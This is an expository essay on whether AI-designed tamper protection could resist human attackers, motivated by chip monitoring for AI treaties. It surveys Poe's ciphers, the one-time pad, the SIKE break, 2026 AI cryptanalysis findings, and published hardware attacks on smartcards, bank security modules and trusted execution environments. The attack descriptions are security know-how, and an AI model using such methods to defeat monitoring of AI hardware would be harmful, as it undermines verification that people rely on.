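# Whether a capable AI could design tamper protection that human attackers cannot defeat

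## What does the argument claim, and what counts as tampering?

Tamper protection is any measure meant to stop, reveal or react to unauthorised interference with a device, a program or a record. Examples include a padlock on an electricity meter and the circuitry that guards the secret key inside a bank card. An anonymous saying, "if humans can design it, humans can hack it", implies that every such measure can fail. This matters most when someone wants to rely on a device that an opponent holds.

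The monitoring of AI chips is a current case. States that agreed to limit AI development would want to know what the others' chips were doing, and a monitoring device built into a chip would have to work inside a data centre that the monitored state controls. According to the commentary on *Article VII*, the chip-monitoring article of a draft treaty on AI, current technology probably has flaws that would let chip owners get round it, so inspectors would have to stay on site, or the chips stay off, until the technology matures. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) is more ambitious and proposes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms added to AI chips that would withstand tampering even by states, with a design open for anyone to inspect. The essay *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* rejects the maxim, arguing that a vulnerability is a broken assumption or a coding mistake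 that someone has to introduce. That argument makes it plausible that a system without mistakes can exist, but it is harder to establish whether anyone can build one and know that they have.

### Poe's ciphers

The maxim has a precursor in the journalism of Edgar Allan Poe. In December 1839 he challenged readers of *Alexander's Weekly Messenger*, a Philadelphia paper, to send him messages in cipher. Morelli's *Edgar Allen Poe and Cryptography* explains that the challenge covered only simple substitution, in which each letter is always replaced by the same arbitrary mark and the spaces between words stay in place. Such ciphers are weak because they preserve the patterns of the language. A group of three marks that recurs often is probably "the", and knowing those three letters helps to decipher other words.

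Poe broadened his claim as he solved more ciphers. In March 1840, in *Puzzles Again*, he wrote that human ingenuity could not concoct a proper cipher "which we cannot resolve", where "we" meant Poe. Four weeks later, in *Cyphers*, he extended the claim to people in general, and in July 1841 his essay *A Few Words on Secret Writing* repeated to a larger public that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve." As evidence he cited perhaps a hundred ciphers from readers and said he had solved all but one. According to Morelli, the scholar W. K. Wimsatt found 36 in the newspaper, and Poe had printed full or partial solutions to 24 of them.

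The one exception came from a G. W. Kulp of Lewistown, Pennsylvania, and in *Our Puzzles Once More* Poe offered a proof that it was meaningless. He took three words from the cipher, "mw", "mlw" and "laam". He listed thirty two-letter English words that "mw" might be, and kept the ten that could become a three-letter word with one letter inserted in the middle, as "mlw" required. Only one chain also gave a word for "laam": "to", "tho'" and "hoot". But then "w" and "a" would both stand for the letter o, which Poe took to be impossible, so he declared the message a fake and his demonstration as conclusive as any in mathematics. The message was genuine, and it was solved in 1977, according to Mental Floss' *Edgar Allan Poe's Cipher Challenge*.

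Poe's proof fails because it assumes that each letter has exactly one mark. A cipher that changes alphabets as it goes breaks that assumption. Poe knew of such ciphers, because he boasted in the same article of having solved one with seven alphabets. He also announced that he had been "foiled in no instance" after he had returned another reader's cipher unsolved because its 51 different characters broke his conditions.

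In *Edgar Allen Poe, Cryptographer*, the American cryptologist William Friedman (1936) reviewed Poe's record and found hardly anything beyond simple substitution. He gave a cipher that Poe had called exceedingly difficult to four students with ten days of training, and each solved it in about 35 minutes. He concluded that Poe's dictum went far beyond anything Poe had shown. Professionals had never doubted that one or two ciphers are provably unbreakable, but these were hard to make practical for regular use. The standard example is the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it.

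One of Poe's readers, W. B. Tyler, who may have been Poe under another name, also objected. He proposed giving every letter several marks, or even never using the same mark twice, so that a solver would have nothing to compare. Poe, in *Secret Writing [Addendum III]*, answered that inventors always think their ciphers insoluble and yet "so far, no impenetrable cryptograph has been discovered". He printed Tyler's two samples but did not promise to solve them. No one solved the first until the early 1990s. Gil Broza, a software engineer in Toronto, solved the second, which has 14 different marks for the letter e, in 2000 with the help of a computer. These dates overstate how long the ciphers withstood serious attempts, since Science News' *Poe's Secret* reports that hardly anyone paid attention to them before 1985. Broza's success also doesn't clearly support Poe's claim, because a man with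 a computer is a different attacker from the magazine readers of 1841.

### Three readings of the maxim

Poe moved between claims that need different evidence, and the modern maxim has the same looseness. It can mean any of these:

1. Whoever designs a system can break it.
2. Whatever one mind can design, a mind of equal ability can break.
3. Every protection so far has been broken, so the next one will be.

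The claim that designers can break their own work conflicts with a rule of thumb in security. In *Schneier's Law*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier observes that anyone, from an amateur to a leading cryptographer, can easily invent an encryption algorithm that they cannot break themselves. The writer Cory Doctorow named the rule in 2004 and stated it for security systems in general. The computing pioneer Charles Babbage made a similar observation in 1864, when he remarked that everyone who knows a little about deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher nobody else can read. If Schneier is right, many designers cannot break their own designs, and reading 1 is false.

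Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, criticizes a different habit, that of treating one's own failure to break a design as evidence that it is secure. He describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on inventing his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, the repaired version in two days, and then the third version. The fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for, which satisfied the client. In Schneier's view, the client was in one way worse off than before, because he now had an algorithm whose flaws were no longer obvious and a written analysis to reassure his customers. A standard review of that kind can prove that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure.

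None of this refutes reading 2, the claim about equal minds, provided that the equal mind is someone other than the designer. (If reading 2 meant that *every* mind of the designer's ability could break the design, it would include the designer and fail along with reading 1.) An outsider of no greater talent might succeed where the designer fails because the outsider does not share the designer's assumptions. Poe was stuck on Kulp's message because of an assumption, and he would have stayed stuck however long he worked within it. Still, Schneier's law is only consistent with reading 2 and does not support it. Schneier says it is hard to make an algorithm that nobody else can break after years of analysis, which does not mean it is impossible.

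The argument from the track record, which Poe also fell back on against Tyler, is only as good as its sample. Poe's sample was mostly the work of amateurs, and mostly of a type he had specified in advance. A modern list of broken devices deserves the same suspicion, because failed attacks usually go unpublished. The list may still be long enough to worry a designer, but each case has to be examined for who attacked the device and what its makers were trying to prevent.

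A more basic limit is that the maxim applies only to protections that humans can design. Even if it is true, it does not tell us whether people could break a protection that only an AI could design. If some device did defeat every human attacker, the maxim would imply that no human could have designed it. Concluding that people will break AI-made protection therefore requires a further premise, and extending the readings to machines does not easily provide one. Under reading 1, the AI breaks its own design, and under reading 2, another AI of equal ability breaks it, so neither reading involves a human attacker. The remaining possible support is the track record, which consists almost entirely of things that people designed.

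The counter-argument starts from this gap. Successful attacks exploit something the designer overlooked. A designer more capable than every attacker might leave only flaws that those attackers could not find, so the design would not have to be perfect. The designer's advantage would have to cover the whole system, since an attacker often needs only one vulnerability, as *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* points out. It would also have to hold against attackers who have AI of their own. The argument concerns what a possible AI could do. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier judges that AI that reliably wrote code without vulnerabilities would give defenders an enormous advantage, but he found that the software AI was producing when he wrote was generally full of them.

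### Tampering, attackers and keys

"Hack it" has no single meaning either, because protections have different purposes. A tamper-resistant object makes interference difficult and expensive. A household safe, for example, only delays a burglar who has the right drill and enough time. A tamper-evident object lets interference happen but leaves a trace that an inspector can find, like the plastic ring on a bottle cap that snaps at the first opening. A tamper-responsive object senses interference and reacts, usually by erasing its secret keys, as the card terminal on a shop counter does when someone opens its case.

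To defeat the safe, a burglar has to get inside. Opening the bottle is easy, but the attacker also has to put back a ring that looks unbroken or make sure that nobody looks. With the card terminal, the attacker has to reach the keys before the circuit wipes them. An attacker who only triggers the wipe destroys the terminal and learns nothing, which is a success only if the aim was to disable it. So a report that somebody "hacked" a protected device means little unless the reader knows whether the protection was meant to prevent entry, reveal it, or wipe the secrets in response.

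The difference matters for policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible, within one to five years, and lists seals, special packaging and video surveillance among the methods. According to the paper, these help detect violators but do not by themselves prevent tampering, so they need enforcement. A broken seal is useful only if someone inspects it and can act on what they find. The same paper lists designing tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties for the more ambitious FlexHEG mechanisms. Designers can also combine the approaches. The FlexHEG processor described in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* would sit in an enclosure that keeps intruders out, shows traces of tampering and triggers a response when it detects an intrusion.

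How strong tamper protection must be depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what the defender must protect. For the bottle cap, the attacker is a stranger in a shop with a minute or two and no tools, and the defender must protect the buyer's ability to tell whether anyone has opened the bottle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets a much more demanding threat model for AI chips, whose protection would have to withstand both physical and non-intrusive attacks by well-resourced actors that may include states. A state that owns the chip can keep it in a laboratory for years, and can ruin a hundred chips while learning how to open the next one undetected.

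Much of the disagreement over the maxim arises because people have different attackers in mind. "Humans can hack it" may refer to people working unaided, people with their own AI, or a state that holds the device for years, and a protection could easily hold against one of these and fail against another. Likewise, the claim that a device is "unhackable" is neither true nor false without a threat model.

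Almost every serious threat model assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* quotes a shorter version from the mathematician Claude Shannon: "The enemy knows the system." All the secrecy should rest in the key, a short piece of information that the users choose. This is practical because of Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that the correspondents be able to change the key at will. An army that loses a key can pick another the same day, whereas an army that relies on a secret design has to replace all its machines once one is captured.

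Kerckhoffs's principle allows a design to be published but does not require it. The FlexHEG proposal does call for publication, because rival states would have little reason to trust a device whose workings they could not examine. Under the principle, a protection that fails once someone learns how it was made does not count as a success, whether a human or an AI designed it.

Applying the principle to hardware raises a problem that Kerckhoffs did not face. His correspondents kept the key themselves, so the enemy had at most the machine and the intercepted message. A tamper-protected chip usually has to store its key internally, and in the threat model that matters for arms control, the chip is in the attacker's building. The attacker therefore has the design and the device, with the key inside it behind layers of metal and silicon.

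## Can the designer of a system always break it?

The maxim could mean that whoever designs a system can break it, or that any equally capable mind can. Cryptography offers the clearest test of both readings when the key stays with its owner, as it did for Kerckhoffs's correspondents, and the attacker has only the design and the intercepted messages. For one kind of cipher, mathematicians have settled both by proof.

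### A cipher that nobody can break

The one-time pad encrypts a message by adding a random key to it, letter by letter. Each letter stands for a number, from A = 0 to Z = 25, and any sum above 25 is reduced by 26 (addition modulo 26). If a commander encrypts the order WAIT with the random key KQDM, the sums are 32, 16, 11 and 31, which become 6, 16, 11 and 5, or GQLF. The recipient, who has the same key, subtracts it and reads WAIT.

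| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | W (22) | A (0) | I (8) | T (19) |
| Key | K (10) | Q (16) | D (3) | M (12) |
| Ciphertext | G (6) | Q (16) | L (11) | F (5) |
| A different key | U (20) | C (2) | Q (16) | B (1) |
| Message under that key | M (12) | O (14) | V (21) | E (4) |

An interceptor sees only GQLF. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter keys, and a computer can try them all in a moment. The key KQDM gives WAIT, and UCQB gives MOVE. To find a key for any other four-letter word, the interceptor only has to subtract that word from GQLF. Trying every key therefore produces every four-letter word, and the interceptor has no way to choose between them. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives a longer example, JAXCPSSFDXWR, which stands for "attack at dawn" under one key and could equally stand for "send supplies" under another.

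Claude Shannon published a definition and a theorem based on this observation in 1949. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any message, so that P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur. If the interceptor thought WAIT was 70% likely and MOVE 30% before GQLF arrived, those odds must still be right afterward. The pad meets this condition because exactly one key turns each four-letter message into GQLF, and all keys are equally likely. GQLF therefore had a 1 in 456,976 chance of appearing whichever of these messages the commander meant to send, and the interceptor learns only the message's length.

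Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. Every message must remain possible after an interceptor sees the ciphertext, so each needs a key that would decrypt the ciphertext to it, and one key decrypts a ciphertext to only one message. In practice, this means the key must be random and as long as the message. The sender also cannot use the key twice, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. The patterns of ordinary language usually let a cryptanalyst separate the two messages. Two parties who rely on pads must therefore secretly exchange as much key in advance as they will ever have text to send.

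The belief that people can break any cipher has persisted despite proof that some are unbreakable. *Unbreakable Cipher*, a paper by Campaigne that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released in 2011, sets Poe's dictum beside a remark by the Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood: "The legend that every cipher is breakable is of course absurd". Littlewood was right, but his example was poor. His key was a five-figure number that gave the starting point in a printed table of logarithms, and the last digits of the entries from there set how far to shift each letter. He thought it obvious that nobody could decipher a single message without the number. But there are at most 100,000 such numbers, fewer than the 456,976 possible four-letter messages, so by Shannon's count the cipher cannot have perfect secrecy for messages of four letters or more. A computer could try every number, and for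 a message of a sentence or two it would almost always find only one that gave English. As Schneier's law predicts, Littlewood had invented a cipher that he could not break himself.

Campaigne thought the question was badly posed. He defined a cipher system as a finite amount of information that two friends arrange beforehand, so it can protect only a finite amount of traffic. Every cipher is therefore unbreakable if it carries little enough traffic, but can be broken if it carries enough. He assumed that both sides had all the computing they wanted. He also argued that an enemy who has the same information as the recipient can understand whatever the recipient can. The only exception he could imagine was if the friends were far more intelligent than the enemy, like adults talking in front of a malignant child. He rejected it because a persistent enemy will eventually work out the meaning,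 or as he put it, "The child grows up." Campaigne asserted this rather than proving it, and a secret may not need to last that long. Still, his argument is a reason to doubt that a cleverer designer could do without a key.

Perfect secrecy also doesn't stop an enemy from altering messages. Suppose an enemy who controls the telegraph line learns from a spy that GQLF means WAIT. He can then send WEYQ instead, which the recipient will decrypt as MOVE. A method related to the pad prevents this. The two parties share two secret random numbers, a and b, both smaller than some large prime p. The sender writes the message as a number m, also smaller than p, and attaches a tag, which is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by p. To an enemy who has seen one message with its tag, every possible tag for a different message is equally likely, so he can only guess, with a 1 in p chance of success,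 and p can have forty digits. As with the pad, the parties need fresh numbers for each message, and no amount of intelligence or computing power improves the enemy's odds.

### Short keys and signatures

Most systems cannot carry a key that long, so they encrypt a lot of traffic with a short one. A common length is 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different keys. An attacker who tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years.

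These figures rule out only attacks that try every key. A simple substitution cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, which the same machine would need almost thirteen years to try, yet Poe solved such ciphers by hand because the patterns of English let him skip nearly all the keys. A modern cipher needs a long key, but it is secure only if it also has no shortcut of that kind.

Tamper protection often needs proof of origin more than secrecy. A device that accepts a software update has to verify that the update came from its maker. Digital signatures make this possible, and they rely on one-way functions, which are quick to compute but can't feasibly be reversed. Multiplication is the usual example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but with the best published methods an ordinary computer could not recover the primes from the product in any reasonable time.

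In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to build signatures from any one-way function f. Suppose a signer will want to answer yes or no. She picks two long random numbers, x for yes and y for no, keeps both secret, and publishes f(x) and f(y). To sign "yes" she reveals x, and anyone can check that f(x) matches the published value. A forger who wants to change the answer to "no" has to find a number that f turns into f(y), which is supposed to be infeasible. For a longer message, software first condenses the text to a 256-bit fingerprint, and the signer prepares one pair of numbers for each bit. Each set of pairs is good for only one message. Everyday signature schemes are more compact and let the signer use a key many times, but they also use a secret value for signing and a public one for checking.

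Lamport knows everything about this design, but that does not help him forge another person's signature, because he does not have that person's secret numbers. The inventor of f has no advantage either, unless he planted a weakness in it. In a system that follows Kerckhoffs's principle, every attacker already has the design, so knowing it gives the designer no advantage. People who expect designers to be able to break their own work may be thinking of a locksmith, who has an advantage because he remembers where the pins are.

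A good algorithm does not secure a product if the rest of the product is badly designed or built. Schneier (1997), in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, observed that attackers rarely break practical cryptography through the mathematics, because other parts of a system are much easier to break. He cited the web browser company Netscape, whose security failed because of a bug in its random number generator. This was long a reason to worry about the mathematics last, but it is a weaker reason now that AI systems are good at mathematics.

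### Assumptions in place of proof

Outside the one-time pad and its relatives, security rests on assumptions that nobody has proved. Cryptographers' proofs are usually conditional. They show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. An unconditional proof would have to settle the open question of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equals NP, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, cannot exist, because a proposed inverse can always be checked by running the function forwards. Proving that P and NP differ would still not be enough, because it would show only that some cases are hard, and a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be a hard case.

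Cryptographers rely on a record of failed attacks instead of proof. Schneier held that nothing substitutes for extensive peer review and years of analysis. But such a record can badly mislead, since an encryption scheme called SIKE withstood years of analysis before researchers broke it.

SIKE was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should withstand attack by both ordinary and quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the underlying idea, which uses secret maps between elliptic curves, in 2011. In 2017 a team submitted SIKE to a competition run by the US standards institute, NIST, and in early July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round of study. At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians at KU Leuven, published an attack that recovered the secret key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour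 on a single core of an ordinary processor. Users of SIKE had to publish, along with each curve, what their secret map did to certain points, and the attack combined that information with a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

The designers of SIKE had not found this attack in eleven years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that designers can break what they design. The case fits the claim about equal minds much better. Castryck and Decru were academic mathematicians like the designers, and they succeeded because they thought of a theorem published fourteen years before Jao and De Feo's idea. However, a single case cannot show that somebody will always find such a theorem. Even this attack fails against related schemes that do not publish the extra points.

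### What AI found in 2026

People broke SIKE without using AI. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) argued that public-key encryption, which works without a shared secret, depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. There were already signs of this in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was then a candidate for standardisation. The other is a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data under a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in production.

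The HAWK attack is also easier for others to check than the AES attack. In his blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. A machine-checked proof helps confirm a modest speed-up such as the one against AES, but often only a human expert can tell whether the theorem it proves is the right one.

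On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several post-quantum schemes rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. For efficiency, the NIST standards ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic's AI found an algorithm for quantum computers that exploits this structure. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial as the structured components get larger, while cryptographers had expected much faster growth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical even for someone who has one.

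The new attack is far from practical against the standardised schemes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks early, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need fewer operations, but they too are far out of reach. The new attack does worse partly because it has an advantage only when each structured component is extremely large. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives the sizes in the standardised schemes as 256, 512 or 1,024. He advised people who already use these schemes to do nothing for now, since a rushed change of keys carries more risk than the attack does. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum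 schemes but expected the attack to improve in the near future.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and none for quantum computers on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counted this, together with new theorems that support the unstructured schemes, as meaningful evidence for their security. The group asked AI companies to routinely publish their failed attacks, including what they tried and how much effort they spent. These reports would fill the gap that unreported failures leave in a track record. They would also be more relevant to the future than records of human failures, because designers will increasingly have to expect AI attackers.

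A different set of findings remains mostly secret. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the advisory to the lattice papers, but British officials soon said the discovery concerned other algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said these algorithms were "currently in use" and the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

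The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, reports that the companies' researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, they were there all along. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not identify the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both companies are bringing forward the migration of their own systems, once several years away, to the first half of 2027.

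Outsiders have tried to guess the rest. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem touches "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". These are the two main families of public-key cryptography from before the post-quantum standards. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the official guidance as a sign that elliptic curves of the most common size may be broken. Neither the companies nor the governments have confirmed this. If it is true, AI found within months a weakness that public cryptographers had missed for about forty years.

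Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, defended the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supported withholding the details of a discovery until there has been time to assess it and repair systems, but she opposed slowing the research itself because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She also disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relays reports that the US administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so. A pause reduces what there is to steal, but it doesn't prevent a rival from making the same discovery independently,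 which the separate findings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest is a realistic prospect.

### A stronger mathematician on either side

Designers cannot always break their own systems. No one, including the designer, can break a properly used one-time pad, and SIKE's designers did not break their scheme even though it was weak. The one-time pad also disproves the claim that an equally capable mind can break any design, since even a far superior mind could not break it. Nearly all cryptography rests on hard problems, and for this cryptography the claim about equal minds is neither proved nor refuted. SIKE fits the claim, but no one has yet broken the full version of AES, which its designers published in 1998.

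An attacker who is better at mathematics can find shortcuts that everyone else has overlooked. Because the weakness was there from the start, finding it also exposes earlier messages that the attacker recorded. According to the NSA advisory that Tsai quotes, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they are able to. Switching to a new cipher cannot protect what they have already collected. Breaking a signature scheme lets an attacker forge new signatures rather than read old secrets, so a device that still trusts the scheme would accept a forged update. The failure of human attacks on an encryption or signature scheme is weak evidence that it will withstand AI.

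A designer can use the same talent to discard weak schemes before anyone relies on them, as happened with HAWK. A designer can also make a system safer by accepting some loss of efficiency. Each extra key bit doubles the work of a brute-force search, and Goldwasser wants designers to choose key sizes that allow for AI improving attacks. CIRG recommends combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which operators can replace a scheme quickly. These measures do not require the designer to be cleverer than the attacker, but they require some foresight about how much attacks might improve. Combining schemes also gives no protection if one new idea breaks both.

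A stronger mathematician could help the designer most by proving that a problem is hard. AI has begun to produce such proofs. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the conjecture as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers have long regarded as a warm-up for it. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, when the table is large. But they establish only that the work grows somewhat faster than any polynomial, while the best known method takes exponential time. A designer could not use such a loose bound to decide how long to make a key.

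AI has also overturned foundational assumptions. In October, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast the difficulty of certain logic problems must grow. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Both results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, whereas a real key has a fixed size.

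A security proof that covered keys of practical size would hold no matter how talented the attacker was. But it would cover only the mathematical problem, and an attacker who can read the key out of a chip does not have to solve that problem.

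## Why have tamper-protected devices been broken so often?

The owner of a chip can attack the key itself, which is stored as electric charge or blown fuses in the silicon, while a cryptanalyst attacking a cipher has only text to work on. The owner can heat the chip, freeze it, lower its supply voltage, cut it open or rest a needle on one of its wires. Even an untouched chip may leak information when it uses the key, because the time each step takes, the power it draws and the radiation it emits can depend on the key's digits. Such a leak is called a side channel. Shannon's proof does not cover side channels, because he assumed that the interceptor sees only the ciphertext.

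### The warning of 1996

Armed forces used to protect secrets from capture by destroying them. Navies weighted their code books so they would sink, and printers made some one-time pads from cellulose nitrate, which burns fast. Both methods needed an alert operator, and enemies who attacked by surprise often captured the material intact. Designers therefore made the destruction automatic. The VISA security module, which banks used to check PINs from cash machines, was a safe with a small computer inside and a switch on the lid. Opening the lid cut power to the memory, which erased the keys.

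In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) asked how well tamper-protected devices worked, using IBM's ranking of attackers. Class I consists of clever outsiders with modest equipment, class II of insiders with specialist knowledge, and class III of organisations that can fund whole teams and the best tools. But they thought the critical question was whether the attacker could be alone with the device. A service engineer could disable the VISA module's alarm on one visit and take the keys on the next, but this did not worry the banks because they kept the modules in supervised computer rooms. Pay-television subscribers, however, could be alone with their smartcards at home and could get several more.

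Even Class I attackers defeated the smartcards. Some early pay-television cards arrived with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster sent a signal to switch off the ones the subscriber had not paid for. Subscribers found that a piece of tape over one contact stopped the card from recording the signal. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smartcard chip, ready for probing, with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. Attackers could also get access to better equipment. A Cambridge team worked out the design of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and pirates could rent time on the machines that cut and redraw the tracks on a chip, which cost several million dollars to buy.

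Some devices had defences that went unused. One family of smartcard processors could detect an abnormally slow clock, which an attacker uses to step through a program one instruction at a time. But the clock also fluctuated whenever a reader powered up the card, which caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the detector. Designers of any alarm that erases keys face the same trade-off, because an alarm sensitive enough to catch a careful intruder will sometimes destroy an honest user's device.

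The most instructive case was the Dallas DS5002FP, which a European signals security agency had described as the most secure processor on general sale. It encrypted everything it kept in external memory with a key that never left the chip, and one version had a top metal layer meant to erase the key if anyone probed through it. Kuhn broke the chip without touching its physical protection. He fed the processor guesses at encrypted instructions and watched how it reacted, until he knew enough to make it output its own memory. Each search was short because the chip encrypted data one byte at a time. The work took him less than three months in a student laboratory, with an ordinary computer and about $300 of other equipment. The designers had apparently not considered that someone without the key could learn anything by writing to the memory, and a stronger cipher on the same small blocks would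 not have stopped the attack.

For class III attackers, Anderson and Kuhn looked at nuclear weapons, where governments spend billions on the problem. They found that custodians backed up the devices with troops, surprise inspections, and rival laboratories that tried to break the designs. The only packages they knew of that were designed to resist a class III attacker with unsupervised access were sensors for arms control treaties. One of these, a seismometer in a steel tube concreted into a drill hole, also relied on random inspections as a backup. A senior official at a government agency read a draft of their paper and confirmed that nobody can keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

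### A casing that held

IBM's 4758, a card that cost about $4,000 and guarded keys for banks, was far better protected than a smartcard. Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), describe how attacks on earlier modules led to its design. Attackers could drill through the lids of early modules, so makers added light sensors and later set the circuits in epoxy resin. But anyone with a few minutes alone with a module could scrape the resin away with a knife. IBM then wound fine wire around the circuits, so that scraping would break the wire and erase the keys.

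The 4758 replaced the wire with a flexible sheet carrying four overlapping zigzag conductors. The filling around the sheet was chemically similar to it, so trying to remove one was likely to damage the other. Very cold memory chips keep their contents for minutes without power, which might give an attacker time to get through the casing, so the card erased its keys if it became too cold. It also had a radiation sensor, plus metal shielding and a power filter to reduce side channels. In November 2001, Clayton and Bond knew of no physical attack on it.

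Many banks ran the 4758 card with an IBM program called the Common Cryptographic Architecture, whose rules were meant to stop anyone from stealing a key alone. Clayton and Bond found that one insider could use the card's own permitted commands to make it export its strong keys encrypted under a much weaker key, then find the weaker key by trying the possibilities. The insider needed one permission, about 20 minutes with the card, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

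IBM had assumed that commands that were safe individually would also be safe in combination. Clayton and Bond classed the errors as specification faults, meaning the program did what its designers intended. In February 2002, IBM released a version that stops the person who checks a key from altering it and blocks the export of strong keys encrypted under weak ones. The release also fixed some unrelated coding errors, which Clayton and Bond presumed were found because the publicity led people to examine the code more closely.

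### Trusted execution environments

At $4,000 each, such cards are too expensive for most cloud services. Intel and AMD instead build trusted execution environments into their server processors, which are meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the data it writes to the memory chips beside it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the hardware and software it is running, which a remote customer checks before sending any secrets. Nvidia offers similar protection for AI chips.

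In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed how to get round all three companies' protections. The team placed a small circuit board between a processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. An earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. These processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repetitions and gradually work out what they stand for without breaking the cipher. The team used this to extract a key used to certify attestations from Intel machines, which let them sign false attestations for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI programs with no protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

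The makers had introduced this weakness so that they could protect more memory. Intel's earlier version for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes, while the server version had to cover a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the older version withstood this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, and that restoring this property means redesigning the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could do this for existing chips.

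In its announcement *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025), Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. On the same day, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. SecurityWeek had reported earlier that month that both companies gave the same response to Battering RAM, a $50 device for an older type of memory.

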